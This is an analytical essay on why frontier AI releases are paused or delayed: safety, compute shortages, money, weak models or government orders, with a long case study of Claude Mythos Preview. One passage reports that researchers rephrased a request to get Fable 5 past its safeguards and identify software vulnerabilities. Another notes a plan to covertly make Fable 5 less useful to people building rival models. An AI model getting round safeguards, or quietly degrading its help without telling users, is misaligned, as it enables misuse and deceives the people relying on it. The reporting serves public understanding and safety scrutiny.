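More than 1,000 people signed early on, including OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, according to Contrary Research. The number later passed 30,000. The best-known signatories also included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Emad Mostaque, the head of the AI developer Stability AI, signed too, but his company was not close to training a model more powerful than GPT-4, so it had little to give up by pausing.

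No laboratory announced that it would comply with the letter's request for a six-month pause. In May 2023, well within those six months, Google said publicly that it was training Gemini, its intended rival to GPT-4. Musk had set up his own AI company in the month of the letter and announced it in July. Critics could therefore say that a pause would have given him time to catch up, a motive much like the one a Swiss biologist had suspected the Americans of in 1974, although this hardly explains why thousands of academics signed. Compliance was also hard to check because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4, so outsiders could not tell which training runs the request covered.

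At an event in April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. He was responding to an early version of the pause letter, which had claimed that OpenAI was training the model. He agreed that developers should take more care as models became more capable, but thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In May he told a Senate committee that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months.

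For those months, as far as outsiders could tell, OpenAI was doing roughly what the letter's signers wanted, without having agreed to it. Altman did not call this a pause. A gap after GPT-4 was not unusual, since GPT-3 and GPT-4 had been released more than two years apart. He said at the same Senate hearing that OpenAI was short of chips, and the company had plenty of work to do on the model it had just launched. If Altman had described the same schedule as a response to the letter, outsiders could not have disproved it. OpenAI announced in May 2024 that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, and it released GPT-5 in August 2025.

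### Two short delays in 2025

By 2025 Anthropic's safety framework sorted models into levels. A model at AI Safety Level 2 might describe how to make a biological weapon, but no more usefully than a search engine. A Level 3 model, which could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge build one, required stronger safeguards.

In mid-February 2025, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of the safety team told Amodei they feared the model could help people create bioweapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025). In the full article, carried by Bloomberg Businessweek, the staff who test Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities were at a conference in Santa Cruz, California. They gathered in a hotel room with outside biosecurity consultants and ran tests while Amodei followed by video.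 They offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to keep the release on schedule. Amodei said they would do a bad job if they did, and told them to take longer.

After almost a week of testing, Anthropic concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared and released it "a little later than expected". The delay may have been shorter than the testing. Amodei called the delay "painful". It came while the company was racing its competitors and closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

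The delay had no obvious commercial reason, since the model was ready and Anthropic had every incentive to release it. Anthropic does not seem to have publicised the delay until Amodei described it in interviews months later. This counts against the suspicion, held by some sceptics, that talk of danger is meant to make AI look more powerful, which might appeal to investors. However, nearly all the details come from Amodei and his staff. Delays of a few days are also common in software, so outsiders would never have noticed this one if the company had not talked about it.

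Later events suggest the worry had some basis. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March that the model had not reached Level 3 but was "getting there". In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and its chief scientist told Perrigo (2025) that the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists make bioweapons. The company addressed that risk by releasing the model with Level 3 safeguards. It did not withhold a model from general release because of dangerous abilities until April 2026, when it kept back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, as *The Deferral Trap* recounts.

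The other delay of 2025 was to OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run. OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June Altman postponed the release until later in the summer, saying the research team had achieved something unexpected that would be worth the wait. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out.

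That is a good reason to test this kind of model more carefully than one a company runs on its own servers, where it can add safeguards or withdraw access later. OpenAI released two versions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, about three weeks after the missed date. Its researchers also published a study in which they had retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model still fell short of the level OpenAI's safety framework classed as high risk. Outside experts had reviewed the method and suggested changes.

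OpenAI may also have had other motives. On the day of Altman's second announcement, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, and OpenAI might have wanted more time to avoid an unflattering comparison, though there is no direct evidence for this. The published tests show that OpenAI did the kind of work it had promised, but not whether the model would otherwise have been ready in mid-July. Its readiness is less certain because OpenAI had already postponed the release in June for reasons unrelated to safety.

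The table sets these cases side by side, including the two in which no developer claimed to be pausing.

| Case | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | Plausible other reason | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Release of the full model | Nine months | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Publicity | Partners' studies; replications by other groups |
| First Claude, 2022 | Public release | About six months, by Amodei's account | Unknown safety properties; fear of a race | Small company without a finished product | 2022 paper shows a chat model existed; no launch plan is public |
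| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Public release, apart from Bing | Seven months | Safety testing and alignment | Product work | Outside testers took part; no breakdown of the time |
| Open letter, 2023 | Nothing | Six months requested | Loss of control over a race | Rivals' wish to catch up | Google was openly training Gemini |
| GPT-5, 2023 | Nothing known; training had not begun | At least several months | None; Altman denied a claim that training was under way | Ordinary scheduling; shortage of chips | Altman's Senate testimony |
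| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Public release | Up to about a week | Possible help with bioweapons | Ordinary slippage | Outside consultants joined the tests |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Release of the weights | About three weeks | More tests, because release is irreversible | Unfinished model; a strong rival | Published tests, with outside review of the method |

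## What do delays forced by compute, money, performance or governments look like?

AI developers often miss their dates for reasons unrelated to their own safety policies, such as limited compute, lack of money, poor model performance or government action. Each cause tends to leave its own evidence, which outsiders can look for when a company attributes a delay to safety.

### A government order

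On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then switched off both models for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

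The government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, and Anthropic cut off Americans too because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. That is believable, since the company said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and nobody can check that many nationalities in an evening. But people who say that the White House shut the model down are treating the government's order and Anthropic's decision to cut off Americans as one decision.

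The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had rephrased a question and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Amazon took the finding to the White House, according to media accounts relayed by Roytburg (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that other public models could find them without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for a model that writes secure code. But Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Some analysts doubted Amazon's motives because it also sells rival models.

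Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect and block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Government researchers tested it and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, agreed that the safeguards were very strong, though the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. The order lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, and customers began to regain access the next day (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

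This was a forced delay by the counterfactual test, even though the dispute was about safety. The government had a safety concern that Anthropic did not share, and Anthropic said publicly that the order failed to meet the standards of a fair process. Outsiders could establish the cause within about a day, because the company published the time the letter arrived and an official confirmed who sent it. The models came back when the order ended.

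OpenAI's case that month was less clear. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June with the government's permission. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the company as objecting that such a process should not become "the long-term default." From outside, the preview would have looked just like the partial releases that developers choose for themselves. OpenAI's objection reveals that the limit came from the government, and a company that wanted credit for caution could have kept quiet about the request.

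### Too few chips

A developer divides its chips between training, research experiments and serving customers. It can't get more quickly, because making chips, building data centres and connecting them to power all take time. If customer demand suddenly rises, the company has to limit customers' use or take chips from training or research.

Computing power was in short supply in early 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reported in April that the price of computing time on Nvidia's chips had risen by about 48% in recent months. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were reaching their usage caps faster than they expected, and the company called the shortage a top priority. Critics have pointed to this shortage to explain why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview that month.

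On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down its video app, Sora, which also ended a planned $1 billion investment by Disney. Sora had launched in September 2025 and topped Apple's download chart. By the end of that year OpenAI was limiting free users to six videos a day, and the head of Sora, Bill Peebles, wrote that "our GPUs are melting" (TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*). A person familiar with the discussions said the app left other research teams with less capacity (Jacobs, 2026, *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, ending $1 billion Disney deal*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI wanted the chips for coding and business products based on its next model, according to Futurism's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*. Sora was also an obvious product to cut because it was losing its audience, with downloads down 45% by January.

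OpenAI talked about focus and resources when it announced this closure. It could have presented the closure as a safety measure, since people had complained about deepfakes and violent videos, and the company had published a post about Sora's safety only the day before the announcement. City AM's *OpenAI sharpens its focus as Sora falls and funding web tightens* reports that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "hard choices" over computing capacity. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that a week earlier another executive, Fidji Simo, had told staff the company was pausing all "side quests"; nobody took this for a safety pause.

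Caps, rental prices and closed products are fairly good evidence of a shortage, but service failures are weaker evidence. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) describes an analysis of user complaints about six AI and cloud services. The analysis counted a major disruption on any day when complaints exceeded ten times the normal number. The leading AI platforms had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51. ChatGPT had only two, although OpenAI was short enough of chips to close Sora, so the count can't be a simple measure of shortage, and other problems, such as a faulty login system, also produce complaints.

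A developer may also have chips but be unable to train on them. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had encouraged the developer DeepSeek to train its next model on chips made by the Chinese company Huawei instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but technical problems persisted, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The model missed its planned May launch. Other reports said that DeepSeek's founder was unhappy with the model's performance. If all of this is right, the delay resulted from a combination of problems with the chips, official pressure and disappointing performance, rather than safety concerns.

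Power and cooling failures can also delay training. A large training run links thousands of chips that work in step, so a fault in part of a data centre can halt the whole run until engineers restart it from the last saved copy. Elon Musk's company xAI, which has reportedly suffered outages, was expanding in early 2026 from more than 200,000 chips to 555,000. Most outages probably delay a run by days, which makes them a reasonable explanation for a short delay but a poor one for a delay of months.

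### What six weeks of chips are worth

The opportunity cost of compute is the value of the best other use of the chips a training run would occupy. It largely determines what a company gives up by postponing the run.

Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second. Training might achieve 40% of that, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Six weeks contain about 3.6 million seconds, so the cluster does

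100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.6 × 10^6 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

That is roughly seven times the research group Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. A company that leaves such a cluster idle for six weeks wastes a great deal.

But it need not leave the cluster idle. The same six weeks amount to about 100 million chip-hours, which a company short of inference capacity can use to serve customers. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, they are worth about $200 million, or about $300 million after a 48% price rise. The 40% doesn't affect these figures, because renters pay by the hour. A developer that sells access to its own models hopes to earn more than the rental price. Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia said in April that AI companies could bring in more revenue if they had more compute.

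A postponed run still needs its chips later, so the company gains six weeks of sales at the start and loses six weeks of sales at the end, when the run would otherwise have finished. The $300 million is therefore not the company's net gain from postponing the run, which depends on how the price of a chip-hour changes in between.

| Price at the original start | Price at the end of the run | Sales gained | Sales lost | Net effect |
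|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $3 | $300 million | $300 million | None |
| $3 | $2 | $300 million | $200 million | Gain of $100 million |
| $3 | $4 | $300 million | $400 million | Loss of $100 million |

Postponing is therefore cheapest when a shortage is about to ease, for example because a new data centre will open during the delay. If the shortage is getting worse, the delay costs money even though customers use every chip, unless all the company's later training runs also slip by six weeks. In that case the company never has to make up the time, so it keeps the full $300 million but stays six weeks behind its original schedule.

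The table also leaves out what a developer loses by having the better model later. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, think this loss is small. They argue that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses, and point out that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has levelled off at about 11% of the revenue from the company's tools. They think developers should spend less on training and use the chips for inference, where the revenue is. That may be right for office work, but it is less convincing for programming and security research, where customers may well pay more for a model that can finish a harder task.

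A company short of inference capacity could postpone a training run without giving up much. Such a delay can still be sincere, but by itself it is weak evidence of how much the company cares about safety. Outsiders can get some idea of where the chips went by watching usage caps. If the caps loosen during a training pause, customers are probably using the chips. If the caps stay tight, the company may be using the chips for research or for later stages of training, or it may never have had them.

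### Money

Developers pay for computing long before the resulting models earn anything. They raise the money by selling shares and borrowing. They also rent computing from specialised data-centre companies ("neoclouds") that have borrowed heavily. When investors lose confidence, the neoclouds tend to suffer first and their customers later.

On 5 November 2026, two days after the Democrats won the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to nearly 12% below its 6 October record, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). Nvidia alone lost more than $400 billion in market value that day. Investors feared that the election winners would hold up data centre construction, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks drop sharply as Democrats win raises fears about AI investment* (2026). One incoming senator had proposed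 a two-year ban on new data centres. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk.

MacCarthy and Klaus reject this account of the crash. They note that AI shares were already falling in October, when the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, then lost 17% of its value. Both explanations could be partly true, but it matters which one dominates because local opposition would mainly delay data centres not yet built, while doubts about revenue could make borrowing harder immediately.

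Neither explains very well why a developer would postpone a training run in the same month. A run due to start in November would use chips already in the data centre, and a fall in share prices wouldn't remove them. The exception would be a company that needed to sell shares soon to pay its bills. Anthropic did plan to sell shares, and the valuation it sought fell from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion, but it had ample cash. A weak market might still have given it a commercial motive for waiting, either to look prudent or to spend more slowly.

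Well-documented cases of a leading developer postponing a frontier model because it could not pay for the training are hard to find. Such cases may be rare, or companies may not want to admit to them while looking for investors. OpenAI had raised more than $120 billion by the time it closed Sora and was still rationing chips, so money was not its tightest limit. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced the closure, it also moved oversight of safety and security from Sam Altman to other executives so that he could concentrate on raising capital and securing data centres. A lack of money would probably lead to cancelled leases, more expensive loans or a smaller share sale before it delayed a launch.

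### Disappointing models

Nobody knows exactly how good a model will be until the developer has trained it. If a large model turns out only slightly better than a small one, releasing it would embarrass the company and use up chips for little benefit. The developer can instead train it further, keep it for internal use or drop it. Companies rarely announce the reason, and the model's name disappears from their plans while the smaller models in the same family come out on time.

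Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024, but in November of that year Dario Amodei said only that it would arrive "at some point". By then, The Decoder noted, the much smaller Haiku 3.5 already matched the previous Opus and was faster and cheaper to run. Anthropic never released a model called Claude 3.5 Opus, and its next Opus model was Opus 4, released in May 2025.

Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that Anthropic's model had beaten its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost would justify. A month later SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, said that the model had trained well and that Anthropic was using it internally to improve a smaller model, because serving it to customers made little economic sense. The accounts differ on how well the model turned out, but they agree that the improvement was too small for the cost. Anthropic might have released it anyway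 if chips had been plentiful, so the standard example of a performance delay is also partly a compute delay.

Meta previewed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, in April 2025, while it was still in training. The next month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers were struggling to improve it enough and that the release had slipped from April to June and then to autumn or later. Meta moved on to a new family of models in 2026 without having released Behemoth. Repeated delays like these suggest that a developer doesn't know when it will solve the problem. But a long safety investigation could also cause repeated delays, so identifying the cause requires insiders' accounts as well as the dates.

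There is less evidence about why Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026. As with Claude 3.5 Opus, the company did not release the large model but kept releasing smaller ones, in this case new versions of its cheaper Flash model. On 30 September, it announced Gemini 4. Gemini 3.5 Pro could have been disappointing, but its successor could also have been ready sooner than expected, leaving Google little reason to launch the older model.

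### Meta's Muse

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that his company had delayed Muse by several months to work on safety and security. He added that Meta had done this without first asking everyone else to do the same. The press had blamed earlier delays at Meta on weak performance, so a reader could reasonably suspect that he was giving a better-sounding reason for the same delay.

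The suspicion is wrong about Behemoth, which belonged to the older Llama family. It is harder to dismiss for a model code-named Avocado. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta had delayed Avocado from that month to at least May because it had fallen short of rivals' models in internal tests. Meta released it in April under the name Muse Spark.

Sources differ on what "Muse" refers to. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls the delayed product an advanced AI model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar* (2026) identifies it as Meta's personal AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Zuckerberg probably meant the agent, because his post was largely about whether people would trust agents, and because Muse Spark came out within weeks of its reported March date,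 too soon to count as a delay of several months. In that case, his statement and the *Times* report concern different products and can both be true. If he meant Muse Spark, they give conflicting reasons for the same delay.

Even for the agent, Zuckerberg's claim is hard to test. He did not say when Meta had originally planned to launch it, and he disclosed the delay when it helped him argue that companies could act responsibly without a joint slowdown. Meta would also have had to fix security flaws to keep its customers and avoid lawsuits, because an agent that can read a person's messages and spend their money is a bad product if strangers can hijack it. Zuckerberg more or less said this when he called the delay the right thing "for people and for us". On that reading, Muse was late because it lacked the security it needed to succeed as a product.

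## Was Claude Mythos Preview withheld for safety or for lack of compute?

Outsiders know far more about Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview than about Meta's delay of Muse. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it was too good at hacking to sell to the public. Critics replied that the company lacked the chips for a general release anyway, or that it wanted publicity before selling shares. The model's prices, a leaked draft and Anthropic's later releases help test these explanations.

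### From February to June

Anthropic first gave its staff an early version of the model on 24 February. According to its *System Card* (2026), it spent 24 hours beforehand checking whether the model might damage internal systems, which it had not done with any earlier model.

The public learned of the model by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in an unsecured data store. In the draft, the company wrote that it had finished training the model and that the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. A few customers were already testing it.

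On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave roughly 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. The terms allowed only defensive cybersecurity work. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2*, the partners shared $100 million in free credits and would then pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated.

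Within weeks Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations, for a total of around 120. The White House objected over both security and compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. After talks with the government and others, Anthropic instead announced about 150 new members on 2 June, each of which had to meet security requirements first. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200.

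A week later Anthropic released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its classifiers blocked answers in high-risk areas such as biology and hacking, and usually passed those requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Mythos Preview never went on general sale. The June government order soon interrupted access to both successors.

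Nine weeks, from 7 April to 9 June, is a better estimate than Amodei's 15 of how long Anthropic kept back a model it could have sold. Amodei counts from February to the release of Fable 5, but Anthropic would have needed part of that time to finish the model and prepare a launch even if it had had no worries.

### Anthropic's stated reason

In the system card, Anthropic attributed its decision to withhold Mythos Preview "largely" to the model's hacking skills. In tests, the model had found zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's developers, in major operating systems and web browsers, and had worked out how to exploit them without human help. Attackers could use these skills as well as defenders. Amodei said at an event on 5 May that the model had found almost 300 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, where an earlier model had found about 20 (Lichtenberg, 2026,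 *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*).

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model, as the company stated in a footnote to the system card. Under the framework, Anthropic assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned behaviour and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It expected the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if everyone could use the model. It dealt with hacking in a separate chapter of the card.

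The hold was therefore more voluntary than one required by a company's own policy. But because no rule required it, there was also no published condition for ending it. Anthropic could end the hold whenever it judged the safeguards good enough, and outsiders had no threshold against which to check that judgement.

The hold also applied only to outsiders. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, reported that the company's own staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, producing data and other work.

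thezvi believed the stated reason. Anthropic had demonstrated many real bugs and won the cooperation of the largest technology and security firms, he argued in *Claude Mythos*, and a bluff would have quickly backfired. This is a good argument that the model was dangerous. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, which makes the danger harder still to dismiss. But a model can be too dangerous to release and also too expensive to serve, and evidence of the danger doesn't show whether Anthropic would have released a harmless model of the same size in April.

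### The case for a shortage

Richard Whaling, lead researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, made the compute argument three days after the announcement. He told Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, that he shared Anthropic's worry about misuse but thought the company probably lacked the chips to serve such a large model at scale. He inferred this from hints about the model's size, which Anthropic had not published.

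Anthropic had said something similar itself in leaked drafts. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model* (2026) reports that the company called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release." The drafts also included the plan to start with security defenders, so Anthropic had written down both reasons at least twelve days before the announcement, when nobody outside had yet accused it of hiding a compute shortage. Anthropic wrote the drafts for publication, so they are not a private admission, but they are the best evidence for the compute explanation because they make efficiency a condition of general release.

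The usage caps on Claude Code that spring already suggested that Anthropic was short of compute, and demand was rising fast. Nolan reported that annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, which implied growth of 58% in March alone. Amodei said in a Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that Anthropic had planned for compute to grow tenfold in a year, but revenue more than tripled in the first quarter. At that pace, revenue would grow about 80-fold in a year. He denied that the company had bought too little compute by any reasonable standard. Even so, customers wanted far more compute than Anthropic had planned for during the months when it was finishing Mythos.

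Early estimates put the price of Mythos Preview at roughly five times that of Opus. If price is a rough guide to running costs, even a modest shift of customers to the new model would have required many more chips. Suppose customers move a share *s* of their use from Opus to a model that needs *k* times as much compute per token. The compute needed to serve them changes from 1 to

(1 − *s*) + *s* × *k*.

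With a fifth of all use and a model five times as expensive to run, this comes to 0.8 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, an increase of 80%. Fable 5 cost only twice as much as Opus 4.8. For a model that needs twice the compute, the same shift gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, an increase of 20%. A company already rationing its customers might manage the second but hardly the first. (Prices also include profit, and customers would probably use fewer tokens of an expensive model, so the true figures could be lower.)

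Some US officials also thought Anthropic was short of compute. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names David Sacks, who advised the president on AI, among those who believed the company had less capacity than its competitors and that its new supply deals would take time to help. These officials may have known more than the public, but they were not neutral, because the administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models.

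### The case for a commercial motive

In April Anthropic was reportedly preparing to list its shares, and it confidentially filed the first papers for the listing just over a week before releasing Fable 5. Announcing that its newest model was too powerful to sell could impress investors as well as warn the public. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, called Glasswing a responsible initiative and good brand-building, because it would appeal to the security chiefs of large companies, which Anthropic wants as customers.

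The writer Om Malik (2026) was harsher, complaining that Anthropic named the model, decides who may use it and controls the story people hear about it. On this view, selective access is itself a product, because a company with access learns of its own weaknesses early and gains a closer relationship with Anthropic, while its competitors may have to wait.

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, sympathised with people who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing, but after using Fable he thought the cautious rollout could well have been justified. In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, he argued that the company sincerely believes its safety reasons and that those reasons keep suiting its business. One of his examples is a restriction in Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic said it would quietly make the model less useful for building rival frontier models, to avoid speeding up less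 careful developers. After complaints, it switched to openly passing such requests to Opus 4.8.

Thompson's argument is hard to test because, if he is right, even sincere people will make profitable decisions. It does weaken the simpler accusation that Anthropic invented the danger to raise its share price. The publicity needs a separate explanation from the decision to withhold the model, since a company can withhold a model because of the risk and then advertise its restraint. Anthropic could have withheld the model without a public campaign, although the March leak had already made silence difficult and 50 partners could hardly have kept the secret.

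The commentator Alberto Romero saw real danger as the alternative to marketing. Two days after the announcement, he wrote in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (2026) that Anthropic was giving up a great deal of money and must have had a good reason. But if customers were already using every available chip, Anthropic gave up only the difference between what Mythos would have earned on those chips and what the older models earned there. Mythos had five times the price and perhaps five times the running cost, so that difference could have been small. The $100 million in credits was not a great sacrifice either, since it equalled a little over one day of revenue at April's rate.

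### Amodei's replies

On 1 May an Anthropic spokesperson responded to the reports about the White House, saying that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional partners with the government (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Amodei has also said that Mythos used a very small share of Anthropic's compute and that the company could expand its use several-fold.

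These replies are a good answer to the officials, who had doubted that Anthropic could serve another 70 organisations. A company whose 50 partners use very little compute can probably serve 120, and the later expansion to about 200 supports Amodei on this point. But low use under restricted access doesn't show how much compute a general release would have required. Use was low partly because Anthropic admitted few organisations and let them do only one kind of work.

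By the formula above, if partners account for 0.1% of all use and the model needs five times as much compute for the same use, serving them adds 0.4% to the company's compute for customers. Expanding partners' use fivefold would raise that to 2%, which even a company short of chips could supply, but moving a fifth of all use to the model would add 80%. Amodei's statement and Whaling's suspicion can therefore both be true.

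In the June interview, Amodei said that a company with enough demand can get more compute, though it "might just take a month or two." If so, a shortage in April could have ended by June. The hold lasted about two months after the announcement, so compute could still explain the delay.

Amodei's other reply was to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who on 21 October criticised Anthropic's response to a controversy over a draft AI bill. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer. One was withholding Mythos. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026).

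Amodei's earlier estimate makes this plausible. On 5 May he guessed that other American laboratories were one to three months behind. Fable 5 came out five weeks later, so those weeks would have used up between 40% and all of the remaining lead. Lichtenberg also noted that OpenAI had by then released GPT-5.5, which nearly matched Mythos in a British government test of complete cyberattacks. But both estimates of the lead are Amodei's, and he gave the October one while defending his company. Anthropic also gave up less than its whole lead, because its researchers kept using the model throughout.

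The claimed loss is evidence of a safety motive only if Anthropic could have used the lead. If it had lacked the chips for a general release in April, it would have lost part of that lead to the shortage, regardless of its concerns about hackers. Amodei told Chang that revenue growth had, if anything, sped up. That shows that withholding the model did not cripple the company, but not how much faster it might have grown otherwise.

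### What each explanation predicted

The table compares what one would expect if each motive had been the only one at work.

| | Safety | Compute | Commercial advantage | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First users | Organisations able to fix important software | Whoever pays most for scarce chips | Prestigious or lucrative customers | About 50 organisations, including large technology companies that maintain important software |
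| Permitted work | Defence | Anything | Anything customers would pay for | Defence |
| Wider access | When safeguards are ready or flaws repaired | When chips or a cheaper model arrive | When it helps sales or the share listing | On 9 June, with new safeguards, a lower price and the listing papers just filed |
| Version still restricted | The one without the new safeguards | The one that costs most to run | The one that can command a premium | Mythos 5, at the same price as Fable 5 |
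| Cost of waiting | Lost sales and part of a lead | Little, since the chips were busy | Less than the publicity was worth | Part of a lead, by Amodei's account; revenue kept growing |

The choice of first users fits a safety motive and a commercial one about equally well. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft maintain software that billions of people rely on, and they are also the partners an ambitious supplier would most want. The high price and small group of users fit a compute shortage, but a cautious company with a large model would also have charged a high price and limited access.

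The restriction to defensive work is better evidence of why the model was withheld. A company that was only short of chips could have let its 50 partners use their allowance for any purpose, and a company selling privileged access would have wanted them to. The restriction made the model less valuable to the partners and saved no compute for the same amount of use.

The split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 best distinguishes the safety explanation from the compute one. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of the launch from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the safety classifiers as a feature of Fable 5 only. The two models had the same price, so they probably cost about the same to run. A customer denied Mythos 5 could send the same work to Fable 5, which would use roughly as many chips. Withholding Mythos 5 from the public therefore did little or nothing to relieve a compute shortage, but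 it kept most people from using its hacking skills without those classifiers. Anthropic also didn't charge more for Mythos 5, which it might have done if exclusivity were the point. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same arrangement in September, with Fable 5.1 open to everyone and Mythos 5.1 still limited to vetted partners.

This is strong evidence about June and later, but weaker evidence about April, when Anthropic had no guarded version to offer and the model was more expensive. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the timing of Fable 5 was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards. But the price had also fallen by 60% since Mythos Preview, and in March the company had promised to make the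 model more efficient before any general release. The safeguards and the cheaper model were both ready by 9 June, but outsiders don't know which was ready last, so they can't tell whether safety or compute determined the release date.

The release date does not seem to have depended on fixing existing flaws. Amodei said on 5 May that partners had found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities and fixed only a small fraction, and the five weeks until release left little time to fix the rest. If Anthropic had originally meant to wait until the world's important software was safe, it changed its mind. More likely, it came to rely on classifiers to keep the public from using the model's hacking skills. That would still be a safety reason for the delay, though the public would have to trust the classifiers more than the repairs.

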